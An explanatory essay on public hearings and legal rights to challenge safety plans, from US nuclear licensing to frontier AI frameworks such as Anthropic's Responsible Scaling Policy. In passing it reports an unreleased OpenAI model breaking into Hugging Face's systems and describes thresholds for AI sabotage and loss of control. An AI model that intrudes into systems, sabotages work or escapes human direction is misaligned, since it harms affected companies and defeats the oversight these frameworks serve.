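# Public hearings and the right to challenge safety plans, from hazardous facilities to frontier AI

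## How people contest a hazardous plant, and what a frontier AI safety plan is

A safety plan is a document in which an organisation states the hazards of its activity and how it will control them. Companies that want to run a nuclear reactor write one as part of their licence application. In the European Union, operators of the chemical sites with the largest stocks of dangerous substances write one under the Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town that a toxic cloud from a chemical factory contaminated in 1976. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable AI models have also published safety plans, which go by different names but are all covered by the term "frontier AI framework".

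Governments let outsiders question the safety plans of hazardous plants through public hearings, consultation and appeal to a court, partly because the organisation that writes a plan also pays for the safeguards in it. These procedures developed for sites, such as reactors and refineries, with people living nearby. Frontier AI frameworks deal with harms that are not tied to a site, and members of the public have no comparable procedure for challenging the frameworks. People disagree about whether there should be one and which members of the public should be able to use it.

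### Four rights over a plant's safety plan

"Having a say" over a plant may mean any of four legal rights, each of which gives the authority a different duty.

The right to see the plan is the most limited. A resident near a large chemical plant in the EU can get the operator's safety report on request, except for passages that the authorities accept as confidential. She may learn what the tanks hold and how far a gas cloud could travel, but nobody has to answer her if she thinks the estimate is wrong.

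When a company wants to build a new chemical unit near a resident's home, the right to comment lets her write to the authority that will decide on the permit. Authorities often run a comment period, a fixed time in which anyone may send written views. Officials must consider these views but need not follow them, so they can grant the permit even after receiving a thousand letters against the project.

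The right to contest the plan is stronger, because someone has to rule on the objection. A resident near a planned American reactor can petition the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to join the licensing case and have a specific objection, known as a contention, decided. An outsider admitted this way is called an intervenor and, as a party to the case, can submit evidence and appeal.

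The NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings* describes the procedure for joining a hearing. The agency last reviewed this guidance in February 2026, before its hearing rule of that November. The resident ordinarily has 60 days from the official notice to file. She must show standing, the legal interest a person needs before a court or agency will hear a challenge. To do so, she gives her name and address, explains what right she has under the Atomic Energy Act to take part, and describes her property, financial or other interest and how the decision could affect it. She must also offer at least one admissible contention. Otherwise she cannot join the hearing, even if she lives next to the plant.

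An intervenor whose objection fails at the NRC can ask a federal court of appeals to set the licence aside. The judges mostly ask whether the agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, and they rarely redo the engineering analysis. Courts also apply their own test of standing, so they may turn away someone the agency heard.

A person can hold one of these rights without the others. In NRC hearings, for example, the presiding officer may let people who are not intervenors make a "limited appearance", in which they state their position orally or in writing but take no further part in the case. Unlike intervenors, they cannot submit evidence and get a ruling on it.

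### What a frontier AI framework contains

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with a safety framework in an edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that predates the revisions of 2026. They include Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

Companies' safety plans use much the same basic method. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests whether its models have it, and prepares safeguards for when they do. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and set a "critical capability level" at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. They also set a lower alert threshold, so that a model doesn't reach the critical level between two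 rounds of testing without warning.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was the first to publish a document of this kind, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The example here is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic describes it as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It centres on four thresholds, each with the safeguards that the company plans for itself.

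| Threshold | What an AI system at this level could do | Anthropic's own planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Filters that catch dangerous requests and are hard to trick; access controls; rewards for people who find ways round the filters; security for the model itself |
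| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage, deliberately or inadvertently, that makes a later global catastrophe substantially likelier | Regular reports on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how staff monitor them |
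| Automated research | Do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or speed it up dramatically | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical AI development; tests of the models' behaviour; outside review of published reports |

"Misaligned" means a system acts on goals its makers did not intend. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The threshold for automated research is the most precisely defined. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher.

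In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, two such years fit into one, and the scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. A company could double each researcher's output and still fall well short of that growth.

The other thresholds leave more to judgment. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. It promises instead to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for each model in scope, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Company experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy,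 then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of the board's members, usually learn of that decision afterwards. But both bodies must approve the report when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks.

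Outside experts have a limited role in this process. Anthropic commits to a full external review when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that an independent safety researcher would consider important. It must also arrange a review whenever the trust asks for one, though that review may be private and cover only part of a report. The company picks the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they may publish their disagreements if the review is public. GovAI thinks the reports make Anthropic more transparent but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

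In November 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, assessed Anthropic's August Risk Report using a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data that Anthropic had provided. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), which quotes the document, Anthropic declared in a securities filing five days later that it had met its threshold for doubled progress, based on what it expected from future models. METR had more access than any member of the public could expect and published its disagreement, but under the policy Anthropic still decided what followed.

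The company also controls changes to the framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not see a change until that day. The July 2026 text was the ninth version and the fifth since late February.

Some of these revisions were small, but others were substantive. Anthropic (2026) records in its version history that it redefined the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The February rewrite was more substantial. Until then, the company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the steps it expects to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow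 alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while careless ones carried on, the world might be less safe. That may be right, and an objector at a licensing hearing could demand evidence for such a claim.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

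AI companies partly choose which hazards their safety plans cover. Anthropic's four thresholds include none for cyberattacks, while Google has critical levels for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that covers both, along with loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. OpenAI wrote it to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, so the companies are no longer entirely free to choose.

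### No site, no licence, no neighbours

Each of the four rights depends on a plant having a site, a licence or neighbours, and a model has none of these.

Because a hazardous plant stays in one place, engineers can estimate how far a release from a given tank would spread, and officials can map the area at risk. The computers that run an AI model are also in particular places, but people living next to a data centre are no more exposed than anyone else to a biological weapon that the model helped someone make. A thief who copied the model could run it on another continent, so both Google and Anthropic count protection against theft among their main safeguards.

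A licence application gives the public an occasion to object and an authority that can act on the objection. When a company applies to build a reactor, the NRC publishes a notice, the 60 days begin, and the NRC can refuse the application. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model happens inside the company. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and its own staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The public gets no notice that the assessment has begun and has no docket in which to file an objection.

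The law can recognise a hazardous plant's neighbours as having something at stake. An NRC petitioner starts with her name and address, and the address is much of the proof of her interest. The severe harms in frontier AI frameworks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control, could fall on anyone. Hugging Face had a clear grievance once an OpenAI model had broken into its systems, but nobody could have identified it beforehand as the equivalent of a plant's neighbour.

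A safer reactor makes the people living near it safer whatever happens at other reactors, but both companies acknowledge that the protection their AI safeguards provide can depend on what other developers do. Google describes the safety of frontier models as a global public good and warns that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones. An objector could therefore win every point against one company's plan and still be exposed to another company's models.

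The public currently has part of one of the four rights over these documents. Anyone can read the published frameworks and accompanying reports, after the companies remove what they consider too sensitive.

There are five competing views on what, if anything, to add. Advocates of a right to a hearing want affected people to be able to present evidence against a plan to a board that must rule on it, on the model of American reactor licensing. Critics reply that trial-type hearings add delay and expense for little gain in safety, and they would leave the technical judgment to expert regulators. Supporters of consultation backed by courts look to European law on chemical sites and environmental assessment, which requires authorities to inform and hear the public and lets people sue if they fail to. Others would build on current AI laws, with published plans, independent auditors and public officials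 who can enforce them, but no formal role for individual objectors. A last group argues that because the harms could reach anyone, someone should speak for everyone, either a funded public advocate or a citizens' assembly chosen by lot.

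## American nuclear licensing and the case for a right to a hearing

Supporters of a right to a hearing take American reactor licensing as their model because people exposed to the hazard can force a ruling on their objections. The right comes from section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, codified in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers whether to grant, suspend, revoke or amend a licence, it must hold a hearing if "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" asks for one, and it must admit that person as a party. The word "may" means that a possible effect is enough. But Congress did not define "hearing" or list the interests that count, so the agency and the courts have spent decades working out what each term covers.

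### The hearing that nobody has to request

In 1957, Congress added another duty to section 189a, known as the mandatory hearing. The agency had to hold a hearing on every application to license a commercial power reactor or a large test reactor, even if nobody objected.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency at the time, both regulated the safety of nuclear power and encouraged its use. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces the 1957 amendment to worries in Congress that this double role left licensing too hidden from view. The AEC had dealt with private electricity companies only since 1954, and the NRC describes commercial nuclear power in those years as "a new, unproven industry". A hearing required the AEC, which had reasons to approve reactors, to do so in public. According to a 1957 congressional staff study, hearings were also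 meant to let people offer their views early without the trouble of joining a contested case.

In 1962 Congress narrowed the duty to hold hearings. The AEC still had to hold one before issuing a construction permit, but it could issue the later operating licence without one unless an affected person asked. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, gave regulation to the new NRC and moved the promotion of nuclear energy to another agency. This removed the original conflict of interest, but the mandatory hearing stayed in the Act.

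In practice, the mandatory hearing became a check on the NRC's staff. After the staff finished reviewing an application, a licensing board or the commissioners asked whether the review was good enough. Members of the public could read the documents but could not take part. In June 2026, the NRC replaced this hearing with a public meeting near the start of the review.

Officials chose the questions in those mandatory hearings. A resident who wants her own question answered needs a contested hearing, which takes place only if she or someone else is admitted to the case.

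### Getting into the case

The NRC's hearing rules are in *Rules of General Applicability* in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations. The steps described here follow the July 2026 text. A revision the NRC published on 3 November 2026 sets strict timetables for cases that open from 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

The resident has 60 days to petition for a hearing after the NRC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. She must normally file the petition through the agency's electronic system, and she needs to request a credential to use it in advance.

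The regulation on standing doesn't specify a distance. The commissioners and their licensing boards developed the proximity presumption in their rulings on individual cases. In cases about building or running a power reactor, they presume that an accident could harm anyone who lives or spends a lot of time within about 50 miles, so a resident doesn't have to show how it would reach her. For a minor licence amendment, or a facility that holds little radioactive material, living nearby may not be enough, and she has to explain how the particular decision could harm her.

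A state, county or tribe with the reactor inside its boundaries does not have to prove standing any further. It can also take part in a hearing someone else requested without becoming a party, and its representative may offer evidence.

Someone without standing can ask for discretionary intervention. The board weighs how much that person would help produce a sound record against the risk of delaying or widening the case and the chance that existing parties already address the same issues. It may consider the request only if someone else has already established standing and had a contention admitted. A reactor engineer from a distant state could therefore use this route to support a neighbour's case but not to start one of her own.

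The contention requirement is older than the NRC. In November 1972 a group called BPI and a resident named Nodland petitioned to join a licensing case on behalf of people in Minneapolis, St. Paul and Northfield, Minnesota. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) records their argument that section 189a entitled them to a hearing because they lived in the zone that a major accident would gravely contaminate. But the AEC's rules required them to set out the basis for each contention, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that requirement, even for people living in the danger zone.

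### A school missing from an evacuation plan

Under the present rules, a contention must usually pass six tests. In a hypothetical case, a company applies for a combined licence, a single permission to build and run a reactor. A woman who lives 30 miles from the site has heard that the evacuation plan leaves out a school. She lives close enough to have standing under the proximity presumption. NRC regulations require detailed evacuation planning within about ten miles of a large power reactor, and the school is six miles from the site.

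She first writes in her petition that the evacuation plan is inadequate and puts children at risk, then redrafts it to say that the plan omits Oak Hill School.

| What a contention must do | First draft: "inadequate" | Second draft: Oak Hill School |
|---|---|---|
| State a specific issue of law or fact | Identifies no defect | The plan's list of schools omits Oak Hill, which has 400 pupils |
| Briefly explain its basis | Expresses a general worry | Drivers and buses go only to the schools on the list |
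| Fall within the scope of the case | Could be about any emergency in the county | Concerns the emergency plan in this application |
| Matter to a finding that the NRC must make | Mentions no finding | The NRC must find reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken |
| Give supporting facts or expert opinion, with sources | Gives none | Cites the county's school directory, a letter from the head teacher and a transport planner's estimate of the buses needed |
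| Show a genuine dispute with the applicant | Cites no part of the application | Cites the page with the list and the rule that makes the school's inclusion necessary |

A board would reject the first draft because, even if the petitioner is entirely right about the plan, it gives the board nothing definite to decide. The second draft makes a specific claim that the company must answer. If she complains that an application omits legally required information, she must identify each omission and explain why she thinks the law requires the missing information.

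At this stage the board decides only whether there is a real dispute to hear, not whether she is right. If one contention passes all six tests, she can litigate that contention but not every other doubt she has about the reactor.

The company may respond by adding the school and its buses to the plan. That would normally end the dispute, since her complaint was that the plan omitted them. If the company adds the school but provides too few buses, she needs a new or amended contention. After the 60 days have passed, she has to show that the contention relies on new and materially different information and that she acted promptly once it became available.

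She would have a harder time if Oak Hill were at the end of her own street, 30 miles from the reactor. Her complaint would then be that the planning zone is too small, but the NRC set its size by regulation, and under another rule, 10 CFR 2.335, a party may not challenge regulations in a licensing case. She could ask for a waiver by arguing that special circumstances at this site defeat the regulation's purpose, or petition the NRC to rewrite the regulation for all plants. The restriction on challenging regulations stops opponents from arguing the same general question at every plant. It also means that a hearing can establish whether a plan meets the NRC's standards but not whether those standards are good enough.

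### From admission to a court

After she files, the company and the NRC's staff have 25 days to answer, and she has seven days to reply. The board should rule within 45 days after that if it holds no preliminary conference. Even if everyone is on time, she could wait 60 + 25 + 7 + 45 = 137 days from the notice to learn whether there will be a hearing. The board can take longer if it announces when it expects to decide.

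If the board turns her down, she has 25 days to appeal to the Commission, the five members who head the agency. If the board admits her to the case, the company can also appeal, but only by arguing that her request should have been denied entirely. It can't use that appeal to remove one contention if another would still keep her in the case.

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board normally has three judges. One must be qualified to run legal proceedings, and the other two must have technical or other expertise that suits the dispute. According to Hansell's 1982 guide for intervenors, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, the Commission usually appointed a lawyer as chair alongside a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. The NRC's staff, who review the application, usually appear before the board as a party, and their witnesses have to defend that review.

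The parties must then disclose relevant documents without waiting for a request, though they may withhold privileged items. Agency staff had a broader duty. In the NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012), officials explained that staff had to disclose every document supporting their review, whether or not it concerned an admitted contention. They had invited comments on whether to narrow this duty. For sensitive material, such as security details or trade secrets, the NRC can set up a procedure that gives would-be parties access before they file their contentions.

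Most reactor cases now take an informal form. The parties file written testimony, and the judges ask most of the questions, with suggestions from the parties. A party needs permission to cross-examine a witness. A more formal hearing, closer to a trial, is available when the result depends on an eyewitness's honesty about a past event, or on somebody's motives. The Oak Hill case would probably be informal, since the dispute is about numbers of buses and pupils. The company's planner and the resident's planner would each submit a statement, and the judges would question both in public while a reporter made a transcript.

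The company ordinarily has the burden of proof, so the resident should win if the evidence about the buses is evenly balanced. The board could accept the plan or rule that the company has not met the requirement. In the second case, the company would have to fix the plan before relying on it for a licence. The staff still handle issues that nobody has contested.

The losing side can ask the Commission to review the decision, but the commissioners may decline. After a final order, the case can go only to a federal court of appeals, according to a Justice Department brief, so an intervenor can't start again in a trial court. Hansell warned that judges usually deferred to the NRC on engineering and on the general wisdom of nuclear power. Intervenors had done better when they argued that the agency had misread the law.

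### What the courts protected and what they let the NRC change

An intervenor won an important case of that kind in 1984. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC required companies to rehearse their emergency plans before a reactor could run at full power. In 1982 it changed its rules so that it no longer had to let people challenge the results in a hearing before it granted the licence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued.

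In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the change. The NRC treated the rehearsals as relevant to whether a plant should have a licence, so the judges held that section 189a entitled an affected person to a hearing on them. The agency could limit hearings to issues material to its decision, but it could not exclude any of those issues. If the buses for Oak Hill got lost during the rehearsal, the resident would have a right to raise that at a hearing.

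The ruling protected the range of issues a hearing could cover but left the NRC considerable freedom to set the conditions for taking part. Critics of intervenors wanted stricter conditions. Hansell quotes a Department of Energy task force that in 1982 blamed delays partly on boards that accepted vague contentions, and partly on meetings where NRC staff helped intervenors write them. Hansell disagreed, citing a congressional study that blamed the delays on construction problems, trouble raising money and mistakes by the companies' own managers.

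In 1989 the NRC tightened its contention rule. Petitioners had previously needed to set out the basis for a contention with reasonable specificity, but did not have to show their evidence at the outset. Now they had to give supporting facts or expert opinion and demonstrate a genuine dispute with the applicant (the last two rows of the table). The Union of Concerned Scientists also challenged this rule. In 1990 the same appeals court upheld it, accepting that an agency may ask for some sign of a real dispute before holding a hearing. The judges allowed for a later challenge if the NRC used the rule to exclude an issue that nobody could have raised in time.

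In 2004 the NRC changed the hearing itself. The agency writes in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that the AEC once believed the Atomic Energy Act required formal hearings in every case. By 2004 the NRC no longer held that view, except for uranium enrichment plants. Its lawyers had drafted a scheme that applied the same admission rules to all cases and then sorted them into formal and informal tracks. The agency adopted a version of it when it expected many applications for new facilities and licence renewals. In most reactor cases, automatic disclosure replaced the questioning of witnesses before the hearing, and parties lost their general opportunity to cross-examine.

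Citizens Awareness Network, a group based in New England, and other objectors challenged the NRC's informal hearing rules in court, arguing that an informal hearing was not the hearing Congress had promised. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rules in *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004), relying on the NRC's assurance that parties could still cross-examine witnesses where necessary to bring out the facts. The judges also thought the rules came near the limit of what the law on agency hearings allows.

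Congress has also narrowed the right directly. In 1980 an appeals court ruled in *Sholly v. NRC* that the NRC had to hold a requested hearing before a licence amendment took effect. Congress responded with a law in January 1983 that lets the NRC put an amendment into force while a hearing request is pending, if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration".

In 1992 Congress limited the last hearing before a reactor with a combined licence starts up. A resident can request one after the NRC gives notice that fuel loading is approaching, but she must show at the outset that the plant fails, or will fail, one of the acceptance criteria in its licence, and what that failure would mean for safety in operation. Even if the NRC grants the hearing, it must let the reactor run in the meantime if it finds reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection.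 The resident therefore has to raise any broad objection to the design or the emergency plan years earlier, at the licensing stage.

### Why supporters value the hearing

The most practical reason supporters give for a right to a hearing is independent scrutiny. Hansell, a former assistant attorney general of Illinois, wrote that the prospect of being questioned by an intervenor "normally results in more thorough review by the staff" of the NRC. He also credited intervenors with discovering, for example, that a plant had one room for its control cables when its owner had claimed two.

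Hansell's argument does not depend on intervenors winning, because the staff have to prepare before anyone knows the outcome. It is difficult to prove, since nobody can see the mistakes staff would have made without the threat of questions. Hansell was also writing before the rule changes of 1989 and 2004. Staff today are less likely to face an opponent's cross-examination, though they still have to defend their work to the board.

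The NRC accepts part of this reasoning. In its 2026 proposal to speed up hearings, it chose licensing boards as the default judges partly because they are independent and have legal and technical expertise. According to Hansell, the Commission of his day also considered intervenors useful because they helped complete the record and raised issues others might miss.

The public record helps even people who never file a petition. Hansell called a licensing case "the one forum" where the company, the regulator, state and local governments and the public could debate a proposed plant. The company has to put its answers in writing or give them before a court reporter, and the board has to explain its decision. Journalists, neighbours and officials can then refer to the same documents. A town council deciding whether to support the plant can use the arguments made in the case without having to pay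 for them.

Supporters also say that people who carry a risk deserve a part in the decision to impose it. Legal scholars treat this idea as part of procedural justice, the fairness of how authorities make decisions. In *Just Nuclear*, Righetti, Lewis and colleagues apply it to TerraPower's planned reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, which received its construction permit in 2026. They contrast present practice with the first reactor, which scientists built in secret under a Chicago sports ground in 1942. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's description of the old approach to siting around the world as "decide, announce, defend".

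Righetti and colleagues conclude that American procedures, though imperfect, offer transparency, many chances to take part and ways to hold officials accountable. They approve of the system giving more influence to "those who have the interests most implicated". Because their conclusion also covers public meetings, environmental reviews and state and county decisions, it is weaker support for contested hearings alone. They also find that nothing in the siting procedures specifically addresses the danger that new plants will be built mainly in communities that are already disadvantaged.

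A comment period can serve some of these purposes, but a resident who writes to an official about Oak Hill School may get only a polite reply saying the plan is thorough. An intervenor gets a written finding on whether the buses can reach the children.

### The intervenors' complaint

Many of the people who use this system say it is too hard to use. In *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert objects that a request for a contested hearing "can be dismissed on procedural grounds". The group thinks the 2026 change to the mandatory hearing made this worse, because it removed a check that didn't depend on anyone's petition.

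Challenging a safety plan is usually harder than in the Oak Hill example, where a parent could notice that a school was missing. If the resident suspected instead that the company had underestimated the pressure inside the reactor building, she would need an engineer who could read the safety analysis and identify the disputed passage within 60 days. The company has spent years on the document and employs the people who wrote it.

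Hansell warned that after admission, opponents would have to pay for lawyers, expert witnesses, travel and other litigation expenses in a case that could last several years. He advised some opponents of nuclear plants to consider spending their money elsewhere, since as of 1982 the NRC had never refused a power plant licence. Opponents can avoid the cost of a lawyer, because the NRC allows people to represent themselves and a member to speak for a local group. In 2026 the agency considered barring non-lawyers from representing organisations but dropped the idea after public comments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Volunteers must still meet the same six tests as a law firm.

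The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said the November rule does not change the contention standard for the public. This gives intervenors little reassurance, because many of them object to that standard.

The tests have a reasonable defence, since without them a person could tie up a board and three sets of lawyers with a complaint that nobody can answer, such as the first draft about Oak Hill. But the tests also favour people who already have access to experts, and they are not always the people who live closest to the plant. This suggests that a right to a ruling is worth much less to someone who has no help in preparing an objection, though it does not refute the case for hearings.

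### What a hearing on an AI framework would need

Advocates of hearings for frontier AI can borrow the reasoning of Congress in 1957, when it distrusted an agency that both encouraged reactors and judged their safety. An AI company similarly sells its models and decides whether they are safe enough to release, and its industry is about as young as commercial nuclear power was then.

The hearing itself would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Suppose a biologist reads a company's published report on a new model and notices that the company tested its filters for weapons requests only with questions in English. Her objection is as specific as the one about Oak Hill School, and she can cite the page, give the fact and attach an expert's opinion. It would still fail the fourth test, because a contention must matter to a finding that the authority has to make, and no American authority has to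 make a finding before a company releases a model.

Congress would therefore have to create a decision that people could contest. It could require a licence before a company trains or releases a model above some level of ability, or give a regulator the power to approve or reject each safety framework. The regulator would need to publish a notice, keep a public docket and have the power to refuse. It would also need judges who understand both machine learning and the hazard in question, just as a nuclear licensing board has both a lawyer and technical members.

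Hearings on AI safety plans would also need someone to set the standards. An intervenor in an NRC hearing can argue that a company fails to meet the regulations, but can't challenge the regulations themselves. AI companies mostly write their own thresholds. If a challenger had to accept those thresholds, the company could make her objection irrelevant by rewriting one. If she could dispute them, each hearing might turn into an argument about how much risk society should accept. Nuclear licensing avoids this choice only because a public agency writes the rules in a separate process.

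Under such a system, if the regulator relied on a company's tests in deciding whether to approve a model, the principle of the 1984 ruling would open those tests to challenge. The biologist would then need to see them. METR reviewed unpublished evidence about Anthropic's models because the company agreed to provide it, whereas an intervenor would have a legal claim to the evidence. Some of the evidence could help a person build a weapon, so the board would need powers like the NRC's to give parties controlled access to sensitive documents.

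The biologist would also need standing, and the 50-mile presumption has no equivalent for a harm that could reach people anywhere. The board would also have to work faster than a nuclear one. Under the NRC's timetable before the November 2026 rule, 137 days could pass before a board decided whether to hear her objection. By then, a company that reports as often as Anthropic plans to might have replaced both the report and the model.

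## The American reforms of 2025 and 2026 and the case against trial-type hearings

Delay is also the main complaint of critics of nuclear hearings. They argue that a contested hearing can add many months to a licensing case and costs every side a lot in legal and expert fees, yet rarely changes anything important to safety. Congress and the President have largely accepted this argument since 2024. Between November 2025 and November 2026 the NRC changed its hearing procedures four times, and it now expects to finish most contested cases in about a year.

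### The critics' argument

The NRC's staff review a company's whole safety plan and can keep asking for more analysis. In a contested hearing, a licensing board then reexamines only the small part of the application covered by the contentions it has admitted. If the staff have done their work well, the hearing mostly repeats work they have already done, in a form designed for lawyers.

Industry lawyers say much of the argument in these cases has little to do with safety. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) describes the process as formalistic, lengthy and costly, even after the 2004 overhaul, and criticizes protracted litigation over issues with little effect on public health or the environment.

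The delay was worse because boards generally waited for the staff to finish their review before hearing evidence. The NRC's model schedule then allowed about nine months to reach a decision, and the NRC admits that the real average was substantially longer. For some licences, including those to build a reactor, the law requires the agency to complete any requested hearing before issuing the licence. A company with a favourable staff review could therefore still be unable to start building, while it went on paying its engineers and lenders.

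In some cases a petitioner could also hold up a licence simply by filing a new contention as the staff were finishing their review, even though no one had yet decided whether there was a good reason for filing it late.

Critics also doubt that trial methods are suited to engineering disputes. Cross-examination is good at exposing a dishonest witness, but a dispute about the pressure inside a reactor building depends on calculations, which a specialist can check by reading them and questioning their author. The NRC has cut back the trial-like parts of its hearings for decades, arguing that they are not essential to an adequate record.

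In March 2026 the NRC also expected to receive up to nine applications a year for new reactors for five years, plus 18 to extend the licences of existing ones. A procedure that was merely slow with a few cases could become a serious obstacle with dozens.

The agency's figures give the critics some support. It granted combined licences for eight large reactor projects and held an evidentiary hearing on four of them. Over 20 years it granted hearing requests in 60 percent of the cases where someone filed one, although boards rejected most individual contentions. Critics can see those rejections as a sign of wasted effort, while intervenors blame the admission tests. These figures don't show whether the hearings delayed reactors or made them safer.

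### The deadlines from Congress and the President

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress wrote to speed up nuclear licensing, became law in July 2024. It set time limits for one favoured group of applications, starting at docketing, when the NRC formally accepts an application for review. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set shorter limits for many more cases.

| | ADVANCE Act, section 207 | Executive Order 14300, section 5 |
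|---|---|---|
| Applications covered | Certain combined licences, mainly for approved designs at or beside existing reactor sites | New reactors of any type, and existing reactors that want to keep operating |
| Limit for staff reviews | 18 months | None of its own |
| Limit for hearings | 2 years | None of its own |
| Limit for the final decision | 25 months | 18 months for a new reactor, 1 year for an existing one |

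Section 5(j) of the order tells the NRC to "streamline the public hearings process" but gives no details. The pressure on hearings comes mostly from the 18-month limit in section 5(a). The NRC calculated that its existing hearing milestones would significantly exceed the order's limits in most cases, so hearings had to become shorter or overlap with the staff's review. Pillsbury, a law firm that commented on the NRC's proposals, points out that the statute allows 25 months rather than 18. A later president could withdraw the order, and the statute's looser limits would remain.

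The order also gave the agency 18 months to finish revising its regulations. The NRC began with a small rule, *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025), which took effect on publication on 26 November 2025. The agency rescinded a "discrete number" of rules that it considered inconsistent with statutes or duplicates of other requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). The larger changes came in 2026.

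### A contested hearing that runs alongside the review

The final rule on contested hearings appeared on 3 November 2026 and applies to cases that the NRC announces from 3 December. The National Law Review summary describes three tracks.

| Track | Typical cases | NRC's usual schedule for the whole application | Expected length of the hearing process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A permit or licence for a reactor whose design the NRC has not already settled | 18 months | About 11 to 13.5 months |
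| Focused | Licence renewals, most amendments, a combined licence that uses a certified design | 12 months, or 18 where the staff aim to finish sooner | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Small increases in a reactor's power, or amendments that copy a change the NRC has already approved | Six or seven months in the NRC's March examples | Under six months |

The two time columns measure different things, and news reports have mixed them up. The Vanguard USA reported 18 and 12 months as limits on the hearings, but those figures are schedules for deciding on the application. The tracks exclude some cases, such as enforcement actions and the last hearing before a reactor with a combined licence starts up.

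The biggest change is that the board now starts the evidentiary hearing as soon as practicable after it admits a contention, while the staff are still at work. Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, thought the hearing could start within weeks. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the rule "preserves public participation".

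The NRC's March proposal set deadlines intended to fit two complete rounds of argument into 18 months. In the most complex cases, participants would still have 60 days to file contentions, 25 to answer them and seven to reply. The board would have 35 days to rule on admission and another 110 to decide the dispute, for a total of 237 days. If a new problem came to light and somebody filed a contention the next day, the board would need another 52 days to admit it and 90 to decide it, bringing the total to 379 days, or about twelve and a half months. The agency changed parts of the plan before November, but its final estimate is in the same range.

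Each case also gets a "Standard Hearing Completion Date", which the NRC prints in the hearing notice. Anyone who raises a new issue after that date must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record, and the board hears the evidence on a faster schedule. This prevents last-minute objections from stopping a licence, but it could also hurt an opponent who has done nothing wrong. Suppose the company in the Oak Hill School example rewrites its evacuation plan after the completion date and leaves out a second school. The resident's objection would face the stricter test, even though she could not have raised it before the company changed the plan.

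Starting early also means she may have to argue before the staff finishes its safety review. Under the old sequence, she could usually read the finished review before she had to present her evidence. The March proposal would reduce this problem by allowing a board to start the clock later if the staff could not yet take a final position on the dispute.

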